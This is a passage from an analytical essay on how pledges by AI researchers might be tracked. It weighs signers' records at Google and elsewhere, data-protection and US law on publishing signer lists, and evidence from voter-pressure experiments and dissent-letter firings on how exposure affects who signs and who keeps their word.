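The label "honoured" is doubtful even apart from the motive. Google signed the deal 100 days before Dean's announcement. If building Gemini under that contract broke the pledge, he had been breaking it for 100 days, and leaving ended the breach but didn't undo it. The invented codebook gave signers 30 days to hand over their work, which is too short to cover him. If building Gemini didn't break the pledge, he didn't need to leave to keep it.

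A tracker should therefore record what a signer did separately from why she did it. Keeping a promise requires only the right conduct, so a signer who avoids weapons work because she finds it boring has kept her word. Her reasons matter for judging whether pledges change what people do. Google's reason for leaving the drone contest is similarly unclear, because internal records show an ethics review while the official explanation was a shortage of resources.

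Liguori explained her reasons for leaving in a letter to colleagues, and *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director resigned in June over the Pentagon contracts. But even a stated reason like this ties a resignation to the deal and not to a pledge, because people who never made a pledge can leave for the same reason. Turner had begun thinking about leaving in February, when he realised that Google would probably sign, and he believes he would otherwise have stayed a few more months. The signing may therefore have affected when he resigned more than whether he did.

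With enough signers, a tracker could estimate the pledge's effect by comparing them with similar colleagues who didn't sign. Suppose 40 signers were still at Google when it made the deal, and six of them (15%) left within six months, compared with 12% of the non-signers. At the non-signers' rate, about five signers would have left anyway. The pledge would then account for about one departure, and with numbers this small, that could easily be chance. The comparison would also overstate the pledge's effect, since people who sign a promise against autonomous weapons probably disliked them more to begin with.

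### The signers nobody asked about

Turner wrote about people he knew, but his argument also applies to other signatories. Musk signed the pledge as an individual, and his company xAI agreed to classified use of its models for "any lawful purpose" before Google did, according to Fortune. His rocket company, SpaceX, was among the eight companies the Pentagon named in May. If Dean supported autonomous weapons by helping to lead Gemini, it is hard to see how Musk didn't, since he could have refused the contract himself. He could offer the same defences, including that xAI sells a general product and that "support" means something narrower. Suleyman later moved to Microsoft to lead AI work, and Microsoft was also on the Pentagon's list. Asking Dean and Hassabis to explain themselves, but not Musk and Suleyman, would single out Google in a tracker meant to cover everyone who signed.

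Turner also criticises people for things the pledge doesn't cover. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who signed it and had campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade, agreed on stage at a conference to push his organisation for a statement on the Pentagon's pressure and promised a poll of its members. Neither the statement nor the poll appeared. The poll was a separate promise, but the pledge only obliges signers to stay out of work on autonomous weapons, and nothing suggests that Russell did any.

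### What a neutral tracker could have recorded

Turner was hardly neutral. He had lost an argument with some of the people he was judging, and had quit his job over it. But he was careful in ways a tracker could copy. He quoted the promise, separated what he knew from what he guessed, and updated the essay when Dean left.

Official trackers can also make mistakes. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents, and its entry on Turner's resignation is titled *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). "Unrestricted" is close to Turner's view of the contract, while Google would point to the sentence about human oversight. A neutral entry would quote that sentence and add that Google reportedly has no veto. The monitor, whose text is AI-generated, did better when it classified the deal as a "hazard" rather than an "incident", because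 nobody had reported actual harm.

By the end of August 2026, a tracker using only public information could have written something like this.

| Signer | What the record supports | What is contested or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Its parent company agreed to supply Gemini for classified work, with no reported veto | Whether the parent's contract counts against the lab, and whether anyone has used Gemini in such a weapon |
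| Demis Hassabis | He co-wrote the 2025 announcement and was running the lab when Google signed | Whether running it under the contract was "support", and what he said about the deal in private |
| Jeff Dean | He restated his opposition in February, was co-leading Gemini when Google signed, and announced his departure 100 days later | Whether he was in breach for those 100 days, and why he left |
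| Elon Musk | His company agreed to classified use before Google did | Whether supplying a general model was "support" |
| Most of the other signers | They signed | Everything they have done since |

None of these entries is "broken" or a confident "kept". A better pledge would have produced better entries, but writing to the signers could also have improved them. On 28 April, the day after the deal, the people running the tracker could have asked every signer at Google how they understood "support" and whether their work was consistent with it, then printed the answers beside their names, as the right of reply requires. The questions would have reached signers before anyone had accused them of anything, when it is easiest to be candid.

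## What a list of signers exposes, and what the law says

On 28 July 2026, the day *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, an outsider copied its list of signers into a text file and posted it on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The list was already public, but the petition's own page shows only 20 signers until the reader asks for more. The copy puts all 1,134 on one page, with their employers, many of their job titles and 70 personal comments. It also gives totals by company: 533 at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta.

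A tracker would want a dated copy like this one. But if a signer changes her mind in September, the organisers can take her name off their own page but not out of the GitHub file or other people's copies of it. Her withdrawal may even attract attention, because anyone who compares the July copy with the current page can see which names have gone. Publishing only the number of withdrawals, to spare people embarrassment, therefore doesn't keep the names private.

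Only people who never appeared by name escape this. By August the petition had 1,376 signers, and Deseret News (2026) put the anonymous share at a quarter or more. Even an anonymous entry lists the signer's employer. That hardly matters at Anthropic, but an anonymous signer at a small start-up would have few colleagues to hide among. Only 18 of the first 1,134 signers worked outside the four largest companies.

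A name and an employer reveal little that isn't already on LinkedIn. A tracker adds a job history, perhaps a guess at what the signer believes, and a verdict on whether they kept the pledge. In Joan's case, the full record would show a university, a drone company and a frontier lab, a promise not to work on weapons, and two years of unanswered e-mails. A recruiter might conclude that she is likely to refuse assignments, and an official that she is hostile to the army. Both could be wrong, since she may have signed because her supervisor did. Signers' comments can reveal more. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, a named signer mentions being a foreign national, which an immigration officer would otherwise have to look up.

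### Does a pledge reveal a belief?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most organised use of information about identifiable people. It applies to organisations in the EU and to those elsewhere that monitor what people in the EU do, so an American tracker that follows engineers in Paris has to obey it. Britain kept nearly the same rules when it left the EU, which matters because Google DeepMind is based in London.

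Volunteers aren't exempt from EU data protection law. Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer at a Swedish church, put up a web page about the other volunteers and mentioned that one of them had hurt her foot. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR's predecessor applied to her, because the exemption for private and household activities doesn't cover a page that anybody can read.

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids the use of data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless an exception applies. Whether signing a pledge reveals any of these depends on the pledge's text. The autonomous weapons pledge calls on governments to pass laws, so signing it almost certainly reveals a political opinion. Signing the protein designers' promise about DNA suppliers probably reveals only that the signer is a careful biologist. A promise not to train models above a certain size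 falls between the two, and a cautious organiser would treat it as sensitive.

Guesses about beliefs count too. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the European Commission had unlawfully processed people's political views in an advertising campaign on X. According to PPC Land's *European data watchdog finds EU Commission illegally targeted political ads on X*, the campaign left out users who had interacted with keywords such as "brexit" and "Marine Le Pen". A tracker that labelled a signer "anti-military" because of what she had liked online would do much the same.

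One exception to Article 9 suits organisers because it lets a not-for-profit body with a political or philosophical aim keep such data about its members, former members and people in regular contact with it. The exception fits a campaign group that writes to its signers every year better than one that collected names in 2018 and never wrote again. The words "former members" give the organiser an argument for keeping a private record of people who have withdrawn. But the body may not disclose the data to outsiders without consent, so the exception covers the registry and not the published list. An outsider who runs a tracker can't use the exception, because the signers don't belong to the tracker.

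An outsider would more likely rely on the exception for data that the person has "manifestly made public". A signature on a public pledge seems clearly to qualify if the signer knew the list would be public. The exception wouldn't cover a signature that someone else added as a prank.

The exception is also narrow. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, said at a public discussion that he is gay. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that this did not entitle Facebook's owner to gather other data about his sexual orientation and use it for advertising. By the same reasoning, a tracker could probably record that Joan signed a pledge against autonomous weapons, but couldn't treat her signature as permission to collect everything else she has said about the army.

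### Fifty-five thousand Twitter users

The closest precedent for an outsider's tracker is a study by EU DisinfoLab, a small Belgian nonprofit that studies disinformation. After a scandal over an aide to the French president filled Twitter in July 2018, the group tried to find out who was behind the most active accounts. Using data on 55,000 users, it sorted more than 3,300 accounts into four political communities, with a warning about false positives in one of them. When critics attacked the study, the group and one of its volunteers each posted spreadsheets of the raw data to show that the work was honest. The French regulator received more than 200 complaints and enquiries.

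The defendants argued that the users had made all of this public themselves. The Belgian regulator's ruling, *Décision quant au fond 13/2022* (Autorité de protection des données, 2022), rejected that as a complete answer. Public data are still personal data, and anyone who reuses them for a new purpose needs a legal basis. Twitter users don't reasonably expect a stranger to sort them by party, but people who sign a public promise have more reason to expect that somebody will check whether they kept it. A tracker is therefore in a better position than EU DisinfoLab was, especially if the pledge mentioned follow-up.

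The ruling is most useful on the duty to inform. Under the GDPR, someone who collects data about people from other sources normally has to tell those people within a month. Researchers can skip the individual notices if sending them would take disproportionate effort, but they have to protect the data and publish the same information where people can find it. EU DisinfoLab had no privacy policy and kept no record of what it did with the data, so the regulator refused it the research exemption. The group pointed to five press interviews where it had announced the study, but the regulator didn't accept these as a substitute.

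The regulator did accept that the study was journalism. A warning to the users might have spoiled the study, and the law at the time didn't require the people doing it to be professional journalists. Belgium has since limited the journalism exemption to people who follow a code of journalistic ethics, and each EU country writes its own version, so the same tracker may count as journalism in one country but not in another. The regulator said the group still needed an impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people in the data, because it was doing political profiling on such a large scale.

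The fine was only about €2,700, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, but the case took three and a half years, which would exhaust most volunteers. Conformally, which summarises such decisions, reports that the regulator was concerned that the published files, which included details of religion as well as politics, could expose people to discrimination.

This makes it harder for a tracker to be transparent. Wang and colleagues could publish the evidence for every score because they were scoring companies. A tracker that did the same for named engineers would risk repeating EU DisinfoLab's error. It could instead let an independent auditor check a sample in private, but readers would then have to trust the auditor.

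### Telling people, and letting them object

The French regulator fined the pesticide maker Monsanto a much larger amount, €400,000, in July 2021. Monsanto had a file on more than 200 politicians, journalists, scientists, activists and farmers in Europe. It scored them from 1 to 5 for things like influence and credibility, according to Bloomberg's *Monsanto Fined For Illegally Keeping Tabs on Politicians, Media*. Monsanto told none of them about the file, and they learned of it from the newspapers.

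The regulator said that keeping such a list wasn't illegal in itself. According to International Business Times, however, Monsanto should have included only people who could "reasonably expect" to be on one because of their work or public standing. A chief executive who signs a weapons pledge could reasonably expect to be listed. A student who signed in 2018 and now designs crossword apps has more reason to be surprised. Telling signers that they are on the list would solve most of the problem, and the tracker could do this by adding a paragraph to the e-mail it already has to send them every year.

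Once signers know about the file, some will want to be removed from it. The GDPR gives them rights to object to the use of their data and to have it erased, but these rights work differently for the two kinds of record.

| Rule | Organiser's registry | Outsider's tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to inform | The signing form can do it | It writes to the signers, unless it qualifies for the journalism or research exemption |
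| Right to object | The organiser stops using her data unless it has compelling grounds, such as keeping a private record that she once signed | The same test applies, and is easier to meet for an executive's public decisions than for a junior engineer's job history |
| Right to erasure | If consent was the only basis and she withdraws it, the organiser has to delete her data | It can refuse where freedom of expression requires the data, but has to delete what it no longer needs |
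| Journalism exemption | It rarely fits a list of supporters | It fits a published investigation better than a permanent database |
| Research exemption | It fits a study of how many signers kept the pledge | The same, with codes in place of names wherever possible |

The right to erasure gives signers little control over copies. An organiser who has published a name and then has to erase it must take reasonable steps to tell others using the data that the signer wants it erased. For the GitHub file, this would mean sending a message to the person who posted it. If he lives in California and the GDPR doesn't apply to him, he can ignore the message.

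### What American law restrains

The best-known American cases about lists of names involve governments that demanded them. In 1956 Alabama ordered the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over the names of its members in the state. It refused, and a court fined it $100,000. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the NAACP in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Members whose names had come out before had lost jobs and received threats, and the court reasoned that fear of the same treatment would deter people from joining.

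The court gave petition signers less protection in *Doe v. Reed* (2010). More than 137,000 people in Washington State had signed a petition to force a referendum on a law that extended the rights of same-sex couples, and activists planned to post the names online in searchable form. The court held, eight to one, that the state could generally release such petitions, partly because public scrutiny helps catch fraud and duplicate signatures. Signers could still seek an exemption by showing a reasonable probability of threats or reprisals.

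The court was stricter in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities to give the state the names of their largest donors. It promised to keep the names confidential, but had accidentally put almost 2,000 of the forms on its website. The court struck down the rule by six votes to three, because governments have to show that they need the names they demand, and California was collecting every charity's largest donors while hardly ever using the lists to investigate fraud.

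If an official demanded the names behind the 267 anonymous signatures on the first day's list, the petition's organisers could cite all three cases, though *Doe v. Reed* would help them least. The cases don't help the 867 people who signed by name, because the government can read their names on the public list.

The First Amendment limits governments, not private trackers, and if anything it protects a tracker that publishes true facts about signers. But a tracker can still bind itself by making promises. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed a man to sue two newspapers that had promised not to name him as a source and then named him. An organiser who promised to seal signers' names until a threshold was met, then released them early, could face a similar claim. Even an organiser who kept the promise might have to give the names to a company that sued and asked the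 court for the organiser's files.

American law does let people sue over a false verdict if it is a statement of fact that damages their reputation. A public figure has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it, while a private person usually has to prove only carelessness. Demis Hassabis is plainly a public figure. Joan probably isn't, although a tracker's lawyer might argue that signing a public pledge made her one on this subject.

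Calling the verdict an opinion wouldn't help much if it implied facts that were false. "Joan trained a munition to pick its targets" is a factual claim, and the tracker would need evidence for it. "He led the lab while it supplied the Pentagon, and we count that as support" is safer, since readers can see the facts and disagree with the judgment. The tracker would have a hard time defending a decision to name all 88 suspects from the earlier example after the first check, when it knew that about half were innocent.

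English law is harder on publishers. Once a claimant shows serious harm to her reputation, the publisher must prove that the statement was true or establish another defence, such as a reasonable belief that publication was in the public interest. A tracker that lists signers in London should therefore have an English lawyer read its verdicts too.

### From a private website to an arrest

Governments can use lists that others have already compiled. Canary Mission is an anonymous website that profiles more than 5,000 people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews, mostly on American campuses. Some were listed for signing letters, according to Reader Supported News' *Trump Administration Used a Transnational Crime Unit*.

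In March 2025 leaders of the Department of Homeland Security told Peter Hatch, who ran an intelligence office there that normally studied criminal networks, to go through a list of names. *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* (Young, 2025), the judgment in *AAUP v. Rubio*, found that most of the names came from Canary Mission, a website Hatch had not heard of before that month. He testified that a small team would have needed six months to go through 5,000 names, so he moved analysts over from units that dealt with terrorism, espionage and cybercrime. The government investigated several thousand people largely because a private group had listed them, and the analysts wrote reports on fewer than 5% of the people they looked up.

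One report was about Rümeysa Öztürk, a graduate student at Tufts University on a student visa. It included her Canary Mission entry and an article she and other students had written urging Tufts to sell its investments in companies tied to Israel. A State Department official noted that nobody had provided evidence that she had engaged in antisemitic activity or publicly supported terrorism, but wrote that the department could revoke her visa anyway. His superior revoked it the same day, and agents arrested her four days later.

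The superior, John Armstrong, testified that what counted was her "activities and associations, which are not speech". The association was remote. A group she belonged to had joined several others in criticising the university, which had suspended one of them, and Judge William Young pointed out that she had no affiliation with the suspended group. People who sign an open letter are about as loosely connected, and they rarely know who else will sign.

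Young made no finding on whether Canary Mission's profiles were accurate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trial Evidence Reveals Concerted Effort to Deport Noncitizens for Their Political Speech* says government files on five students, which the court released in January 2026, repeat the website's unvetted allegations. The institute isn't neutral, since its lawyers represented the professors who sued. But the judgment itself quotes a file on another student, Mahmoud Khalil, that includes Canary Mission's description of his part in a protest. A tracker's "broken" label could end up in a government file in the same way, without the accompanying note on what "support" means.

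The judge ruled that officials had set out to chill the speech of non-citizens and violated the First Amendment. The Knight First Amendment Institute reports that he declared the deportation policy unconstitutional in January 2026. Both sides appealed, and the case was still open in August, the date of the ACLU of Maine's *AAUP v Rubio Amicus Brief* (2026). Even if the professors win, officials can go on reading websites, because the judge condemned only punishing people for their views.

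There is no sign that American officials have used an AI pledge this way, and a petition signed by Anthropic's chief executive would be an unlikely first choice. They would be more likely to use a pledge to refuse military work, particularly during a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Signers on visas would be the most exposed. The law that lets the government deport people on foreign policy grounds protects lawful beliefs and associations, unless the Secretary of State personally finds a compelling reason to override that protection. The separate power to revoke a visa, which Armstrong used against Öztürk, has no such protection.

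The six months of work that Hatch hoped to avoid is no longer much of an obstacle either. At the prices Lermen and colleagues paid, AI agents could look up 5,000 people for at most $20,000.

### What each safeguard costs

The simplest protection is to publish only totals. A figure such as "84% of signers kept the pledge" doesn't show what any one signer did, so it can't be used against them in a visa application. But totals for small groups can still expose people. If a start-up has two signers and the tracker reports that one of them broke the pledge, the other knows who it was. Trackers can avoid this by publishing no figure for groups of fewer than, say, ten. Even in a larger group, though, reporting that all 40 signers at one company broke the pledge exposes every one of them.

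Totals also hide powerful signers. Hassabis and Musk were worth asking about because they ran the organisations that made the deals, and an average over 5,218 signatures would have hidden them. A tracker could name executives, whose public decisions are fair to discuss, and include everyone else only in the totals. It would then need a rule for who counts as an executive, and some vice presidents will object to being included.

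Short retention means deleting what the tracker no longer needs. After scoring a year's replies, it could delete the accounts of people's work and keep only the verdict and the date, so a thief or a court would find much less. The organisers of "We Will Not Be Divided" took this to an extreme by deleting anonymous signers' details within 24 hours. But once the replies are gone, nobody can rescore them if the codebook turns out to be wrong, or notice that what Joan wrote in 2029 contradicts what she wrote in 2027. The tracker also has to set its deletion schedule before any trouble starts, because destroying records after a subpoena arrives can be a crime.

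A tracker can also store identities separately. One person keeps a file that matches names to codes, and another keeps the answers under the codes alone, so that neither file is much use if it leaks. This works well for yearly questionnaires as long as the answers are short, since a detail such as "I left the translation team in March to join a drone company" would identify the writer to many colleagues. Separate storage is poorly suited to checks against patents and papers, because the people searching need the names. And if the first person loses the file of names and codes, the tracker can't connect this year's answers with last year's.

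If the tracker asks for consent at signing, it will lose some signers, but those who remain will know what they have agreed to. The form could have separate boxes for appearing on the public list, getting a yearly e-mail and letting the tracker publish a verdict. European law requires that people can withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, so a signer who is about to be found in breach of the pledge can withdraw consent to the verdict. The tracker would have to respect that, but it should report how many signers withdrew.

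For older pledges, it is too late to ask at signing. The people who signed the autonomous weapons pledge gave the Future of Life Institute their e-mail addresses so that it could verify them. Writing to ask whether they had kept the pledge would probably be close enough to that purpose. Giving the addresses to an outside tracker would not be, so the institute would do better to send the tracker's questions itself.

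The terms a signer consents to also bind only the people who asked for consent. An honest form would therefore say something like, "We will publish your name and employer. Other people will copy them, perhaps on the first day. If you withdraw, we will remove you from our list, but we can't remove you from the copies."

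## How public exposure changes who signs and who keeps their word

People who expect others to see what they do have more reason to keep a pledge, but also more reason not to sign one. Researchers have measured both effects, though mostly in voters and political donors, who usually have less to lose than an engineer at a frontier lab.

### Telling the neighbours

*Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (Gerber, Green and Larimer, 2008) tested whether people are more likely to vote when others can find out whether they did. American voting records show who voted, though not for whom. The study used Michigan's August 2006 primary, in which the Democratic governor and senator had no opponents in their own party and only 17.7% of registered voters took part. Eleven days before the election, the researchers sent a letter to each of about 80,000 randomly chosen households and nothing to another 99,999.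 Afterwards they looked up who had voted.

There were four versions of the letter. All of them urged people to do their civic duty and vote.

| Letter | What it added | Turnout | Gain over no letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No letter | | 29.7% | |
| Civic duty | Nothing else | 31.5% | 1.8 points |
| Being studied | A notice that researchers would check who voted but tell nobody | 32.2% | 2.5 points |
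| Own household | A chart of who at the address had voted in two earlier elections, with an update to follow | 34.5% | 4.8 points |
| Neighbours | The same chart with the neighbours' records as well | 37.8% | 8.1 points |

(Turnout was higher than in the state as a whole because the researchers had left out people who didn't vote in 2004.)

A tracker that checks signers privately and publishes only totals is most like the "being studied" letter, which raised turnout by just 0.7 points more than the plain reminder. A tracker that publishes verdicts on named people is more like the neighbours letter, which raised it by 6.3 points more than the reminder. So the kind of checking that best protects signers' privacy also seems to have the least effect. Even the neighbours letter got only about one in nine of the people who would otherwise have stayed at home to vote, and 62% of those who received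 it didn't vote.

The effect was much smaller when researchers tried a similar letter in an election people cared about. In 2012, Wisconsin voted on whether to remove its governor, after the most expensive campaign in the state's history. Rogers, Green and colleagues (2017), in *Social Pressure and Voting*, studied a campaign group that sent versions of the neighbours letter to most of 664,020 likely Democratic voters. The letter raised turnout by only 1.0 percentage point, from about 65%. Many of these people were likely to vote anyway, since 42% already had a better than 90% chance of voting. Among those with a 40% to 60% chance, the letter raised turnout by 3.6 points. Rogers and colleagues had also changed some of the letter's wording, which may have weakened its effect.

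Milder letters have also continued to raise turnout modestly. *The Generalizability of Social Pressure Effects on Turnout Across High-Salience Electoral Contexts* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2016) analysed an experiment on 1.96 million people in 17 states. Letters that showed people their own voting record raised turnout by 0.7 points, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 points in earlier studies of less prominent elections. Other ways of getting people to vote also work less well in prominent elections. *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience* reanalysed 240 field experiments and found that the effects were 33% to 76% smaller.

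So exposure seems to make people more likely to do what others expect of them, but mostly people who could have gone either way. The effect also fades. In the presidential election five months after the Wisconsin vote, people who had received the letter were only about 0.4 percentage points more likely to vote.

### Why a pledge is harder to enforce than a vote

Gerber and colleagues describe the decision to vote with a formula. Leaving out the tiny chance that one vote decides the election, it says roughly that a person votes if

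sense of duty + (chance that others find out × how much she minds what they think) > cost of voting

The neighbours letter mainly raised the chance that others would find out whether the recipient had voted. The researchers found no sign that this pressure weakened people's own sense of duty. The letters worked about equally well on people who voted often and people who rarely did.

People give up much more to keep a pledge about AI work than to vote. Voting may take an hour, while an engineer who turns down a project can lose a promotion or her job. Others are much less likely to find out whether she kept her word, because a lab keeps most records of its engineers' work to itself, whereas the state keeps a complete record of who voted. Voting also takes place on one day, while an engineer who has sworn off weapons has to refuse every weapons project for years.

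The effect of exposure also depends on whose opinion the signer cares about. Nearly everybody in Michigan agreed that people ought to vote, so the neighbours' disapproval encouraged voting. An engineer's closest equivalent to neighbours is her colleagues, and some of them may be working on the project she promised to avoid. If they know about the pledge, they may think less of her for keeping it.

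Exposure should therefore work best on promises about things outsiders can see, such as where somebody works, and on executives whose decisions make the news. It probably has little effect on an engineer whose work is secret, whatever the tracker's operators threaten to publish.

People also can't escape voting records as easily as they can avoid a pledge. Many people who received the neighbours letter in Michigan phoned to demand that the senders leave them alone. In Wisconsin the group received 2,162 emails and other messages, about one for every 300 letters, and those that the researchers could read were furious. But the angry voters were still in the records. Somebody who dislikes being tracked can decline to sign a pledge, and the organisers may never learn that they lost a signatory.

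### Signing without a name

Counting how many signers hide their names when they can is one way to look for fear among them. When "We Will Not Be Divided" had just over 450 signatures, about half were anonymous. In the first day's copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 signatures (24%) were anonymous. The Amazon letter that Paoli describes had more than 1,000 signers in 2025, and the organisers published none of their names.

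These differences are consistent with the risks the signers faced. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, so most of the people on that list were agreeing with their employer. The Amazon staff were accusing their employer of abandoning its climate goals and helping to build a "militarized surveillance state". Amazon had announced about 14,000 job cuts the month before, and a manager choosing whom to cut might remember who had signed.

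The signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" also had to worry about the government. Engadget reports that the defence secretary was threatening to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing the Pentagon's terms. Almost 400 of the early signers worked at Google, which was in talks with the Pentagon about classified work. OpenAI's chief executive gave staff there some reassurance that day, telling them the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic.

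This doesn't prove that fear explains the gap. The letters differed in other ways, and the Amazon signers, who ranged from supermarket cashiers to IT support staff, may not have had the option of being named. People also stay anonymous because they dislike attention, expect abuse online or don't want to seem to speak for their company. A famous scientist also has more reason to sign by name than a junior engineer, because her name is most of what she adds to the list.

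A comparison within one letter would be more convincing than one between letters about different things. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained on the day *Pacing the Frontier* came out that his rivals' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Meta's chief scientist signed anyway. If fear of employers matters, Meta's ordinary staff should have hidden their names more often than Anthropic's. Anyone could check this, because the saved copy lists employers even for anonymous signers, though the answer would be rough with only 62 signers at Meta.

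Even a perfect count would miss the most frightened people, because they didn't sign. It could also miss pressure to sign. When a chief executive signs, some employees may sign because they want him to see their names, and they may be the least likely to keep their promise later.

### What happened to people who signed by name

On 30 June 2025, about 270 current and former employees of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) signed a "Declaration of Dissent" against the agency's leadership. They said they were acting as private citizens. Three days later, the agency put about 140 of them on leave and under investigation. A letter from 22 senators, which the Office of Senator Murray (2026) published a year later, says the EPA eventually fired 20 people and suspended the rest. That is about one in seven of the people it investigated. Government Executive's *EPA workers fired over dissent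 letter appeal to MSPB* (2025) puts the number fired in early October at around 15.

The first people the EPA fired had "openly signed" the dissent statement, according to Scientific American's *EPA Fires ‘Dissent’ Statement Signers*. The agency reportedly said it had picked people in public-facing roles. But seven of those fired say in a lawsuit that the agency chose them because they had fewer job protections than their colleagues, according to Wagner (2026), *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations*. Seven of the people fired were still on probation, which makes employees easier to dismiss.

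The EPA's own staff had advised against punishing the signers. An ethics official saw no problem with employees signing on their own time, and PEER's *Blockbuster New Documents Show EPA Employees Should Never Have Been Fired* (2026) adds that a personnel lawyer warned against retaliation the day before the agency acted. The dispute was still growing in September 2026, when a union sued the EPA, claiming the agency had ended the union's contract partly to make it easier to discipline signers (Wagner, *EPA union sues management over contract termination*, 2026).

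Staff at other agencies signed similar letters and mostly fared better than those at the EPA. PEER's *EPA Alone Pursues Discipline Against Federal Workers Who Signed Dissent Letter* (2026) compares how the agencies responded. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) put more than a dozen signers on paid leave for eight months, then took them back. The National Institutes of Health did the same to one person for about six months. NASA and the National Science Foundation disciplined nobody. PEER is helping to represent fired EPA employees, so it has an interest in making the EPA look unusually harsh, but the contrast is large enough to hold even if the comparison is somewhat biased.

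A cautious person could take this as a warning, because people who did much the same thing suffered very different consequences depending on who ran their agency, which they couldn't have predicted. Some lost their jobs despite official advice that they had done nothing wrong. Eight months of paid leave is also a punishment of a sort, even for someone who then returns to her job.

The cases are only partly comparable to AI pledges. The EPA's staff were publicly attacking their own boss, which is more provocative than promising to buy DNA from careful suppliers. But as government employees, they had constitutional protection against their employer. The First Amendment doesn't stop a private lab from firing an engineer over something she signed, though California and some other states protect employees' political activity. The senators warned of a chilling effect, in which people hold back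 from lawful speech for fear of the consequences. The firings make that plausible, but they don't show how many people now refuse to sign.

### Political donors

Government websites often list the names of Americans who give money to politicians. Researchers have tried to measure how this exposure affects donors, but their findings conflict.

The evidence closest to signing a pledge comes from a 2010 survey of 2,500 adults. La Raja (2011), in *Does Transparency of Political Activity Have a Chilling Effect on Participation?*, asked people how likely they were to sign a petition for a cause they believed in but their friends or co-workers disliked. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average answer was 70, but it fell to 64 when people were told the petition would be "posted publicly on the Web". The drop is real but modest, and nobody knows how many points on the scale amount to a lost signature.

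A second survey suggests that public exposure deters some people much more than others. La Raja (2013), in *Political Participation and Civic Courage*, asked 1,000 people what they would give to a candidate they agreed with. Telling them that donors' names would appear online made no clear difference to how many would give. But among people whose views differed greatly from those of their family, co-workers and neighbours, the share willing to give fell by roughly 35 percentage points. That group had only 111 people, whom La Raja split between four versions of the question, so the true drop could be much smaller.

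Records of real donations are more reassuring. *In the Shadows of Sunlight* (Wood and Spencer, 2016) studied state elections from 2000 to 2008 and estimated that each candidate lost less than one donor on average when contributions became more visible. It found no special effect on small donors or on people with unusual views. According to Public Affairs Council's *Does Public Disclosure Chill Campaign Contributions?*, the study compared 175,000 contributions in 14 states that had tightened their disclosure rules and five that hadn't.

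Seattle sends each voter four $25 vouchers to give to local candidates, and publishes who gave them to whom. Wood, Elmendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the (Participation) Gap*, found that people who disagreed with their neighbours were slightly more likely to use their vouchers, although the researchers had expected them to avoid doing so. However, Seattle's neighbourhoods are politically similar, so few people differed much from their neighbours.

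For donors, the records deserve more weight than the surveys, because people who imagine giving money don't always behave like people who give it. But La Raja points out that many donors may not realise their names will be published, in which case publicity can't deter them. People who sign an AI pledge can see the list of names above the form, and their employer, unlike a donor's neighbours, can fire them. The donor research is therefore a reason to doubt that publicity alone deters many people, but it can't show what happens when the publicity reaches someone with power over them.

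### Visas, shares and contracts

Some lab employees could lose their visa status as well as their salary. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional walkout that would keep names secret until enough people had signed. It cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the top AI talent in the United States was educated abroad, mostly in China and India. Some of these people have since become citizens or permanent residents, but the rest may be on visas such as the H-1B, which tie their right to stay to their employer.

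Shares can make it hard to leave in a different way. A lab typically pays an engineer partly in shares that she earns over several years, and if she leaves early she forfeits any she hasn't yet earned. Even the shares she has earned may be hard to sell while the company is private. She can be rich on paper but unable to go six months without pay, which is one reason for refusing given in the walkout proposal. Keeping a promise to resign also means giving up more money as the company's value rises, so someone who signed sincerely in 2024 may have far more to lose in 2027.

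Employment contracts add their own risks. Most American employees can be dismissed for almost any reason, including refusing an assignment. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice in May 2024 after a public outcry, but an engineer who remembers it might reasonably want a lawyer to read her contract before she agrees to answer a tracker's questions every year.

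Signing any public list carries all these risks, but tracking prolongs them. People gradually lose interest in a name on an old petition, whereas a yearly entry keeps it current while an engineer may be waiting for a green card or for her shares to vest.

### A thousand signers or seven hundred

An organiser deciding whether to track a pledge can compare how many promises would be kept with and without tracking. Suppose 1,000 people would sign an untracked pledge and half of them would keep it, giving 500 kept promises. If tracking puts off 300 people, more than 500 of the remaining 700, or about 71%, would have to keep the pledge for tracking to do better.

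More generally,

break-even rate = rate without tracking / share of signers who still sign

If tracking deters only 100 people from signing, 56% of the remaining signers have to keep the pledge to match the number who would have kept it without tracking. If it deters 500, all of the remaining signers have to keep it.

The voting experiments suggest how much tracking might improve behaviour. If it raised the share of signers who keep the pledge from 50% to 58.1%, matching the 8.1-point gain in Michigan, the organiser could lose 139 of the 1,000 signers without reducing the number who keep it. With Wisconsin's gain of one point, she could lose only 19. Pledging differs from voting, so these numbers are only a guide, but they suggest that better behaviour alone would be very unlikely to make up for a loss of 300.

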